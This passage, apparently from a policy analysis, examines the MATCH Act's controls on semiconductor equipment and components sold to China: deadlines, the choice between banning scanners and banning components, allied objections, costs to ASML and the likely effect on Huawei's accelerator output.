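The June text is less strict on deadlines and licences but more specific about subcomponents. Within 90 days, officials would have to assess electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, and certain radio-frequency generators and matching networks. If they left one of these off the control list, they would have to explain why to Congress and certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there. Chinese toolmakers still rely on foreign suppliers for most of these parts.

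The April text also named the tools memory makers need to etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM's stacked chips. The June text doesn't name them, although officials could add them after their review. If HBM limits production of Huawei's best accelerators, leaving these tools out removed one of the bill's most direct ways to slow that production.

In July, the plan was to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the Senate's defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it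 might slip to 2027. But on 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included all three measures, which were not yet law but which Congress was on track to pass within days.

If the act became law on 31 December 2026 with the June deadlines, American controls would reach uncooperative allies by late August 2027, or late October with an extension. With the scenario's 12 months of stock, the controls would not reduce chip output until about October 2029. If toolmakers bought parts at double the normal rate during the eight months of warning, that date would move to mid-2030. The act would expire at the end of 2031, so it might reduce chip output for only 18 months to two years before Congress had to renew it. The Commerce Department could keep similar controls under other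 laws.

The US government can act much faster against a single buyer. In April 2026 it sent letters that halted tool sales to Hua Hong, which was preparing its own 7 nm process. Such letters require a supplier to get a licence to sell to a particular customer, and they take effect without a new public rule. They can immediately delay a new line if it lacks American tools, but the buyer can get around them if Japanese or Dutch companies can sell it equivalents.

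### Machines first or components first?

The American Enterprise Institute favors controlling exports of whole scanners before their components. McGuire also lists whole tools first, but he wants to stop component sales from allied countries to Chinese toolmakers too, so the two disagree mainly about whether component controls can come later.

The institute has the stronger argument on lithography. China could build only about five immersion scanners in 2026, but it bought about 90 from ASML in 2024. If ASML kept selling complete machines, cutting off components would leave China's larger source of scanners untouched. A scanner ban would also need only two governments to cooperate, because ASML and Nikon are the only foreign suppliers of immersion machines.

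For etching and deposition, McGuire's argument is stronger. Chinese toolmakers already sell these machines in volume, so banning only foreign machines would send them more orders, which they could fill using Japanese and European parts. Banning only the parts would also fail, because fabs could import complete machines. In the scenario, banning both increases the delay from about five months to almost 11.

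Delaying a component ban also makes it easier to survive. If a government announced scanner controls now and component controls that start two years later, Chinese toolmakers would have time to stockpile the parts they need. At 2024 volumes, a year's supply of foreign subsystems for China's toolmakers and fabs would cost about $2.5 billion, and most of the parts could be stored in a warehouse. The 90 scanners China bought that year would cost more than twice as much, at an average price of about $70 million each.

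However, components are harder to police. ASML knows where each of its scanners is, but a component manufacturer may not know where parts sold through distributors end up. Component suppliers also work in more countries, including Switzerland, Germany and Britain. A short list of parts that are hard to make and have few other uses, such as advanced electrostatic chucks and matching networks, would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything in an etch tool. The June amendment's list for review is a step toward this approach, although its separate restrictions on Chinese toolmakers go much further.

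Governments could also leave sales alone and restrict only servicing and spare parts in advanced fabs. That would affect current output sooner than either approach. But it would hit fabs that have already paid for their machines, and it would probably drive them to hire independent engineers and train their own.

### The case against tighter controls

Allied governments object to Washington deciding what their companies may sell. The Dutch government told Politico that the MATCH Act's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on such restrictions rather than have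 one country impose them, according to IO+.

Allied resistance could weaken a ban even if Washington has the legal power to impose one. Washington's strongest threat against ASML is to cut off its access to American technology, such as Cymer's light sources. But Intel and TSMC depend on ASML's scanners, so carrying out the threat would damage the chip industry that the controls are meant to protect. An allied government that cooperates unwillingly can also grant licences freely or enforce the rules slowly.

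The costs to toolmakers would be large but probably not ruinous. JPMorgan's analysts estimated that the act would cut ASML's revenue by 10% and its earnings per share by about 12% (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). In the worst case, ASML could also lose up to half of its revenue from servicing existing immersion machines. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, so a 10% cut would mean losing roughly half of its Chinese business. Strong demand for AI chips elsewhere would offset some of ASML's losses, but a smaller supplier that sells mainly to Chinese toolmakers might have no other customers.

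ASML argues that a ban would be counterproductive. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. ASML has sales to protect. Its argument is also weaker for scanners than for parts, because Beijing was already funding domestic scanners while ASML was still selling them to China.

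China could also retaliate. In July, Beijing condemned the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in the magnets of many precision machines, and blocked chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations after the Dutch government intervened in the company. Similar retaliation could cost carmakers and electronics companies more than the tool industry loses in sales.

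Those costs bring a fairly small reduction in computing power if components are the only new target. If the 280,000 accelerators lost in 2030 in the main scenario performed like Huawei's 2026 models, they would equal about 42,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 4-bit calculations. Smugglers or licensed exporters could make up for the year's loss by delivering that many B300s. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would block sales of chips in that class to China for at least 18 months, but the component ban in the scenario would take longer than that to reduce Chinese output at all.
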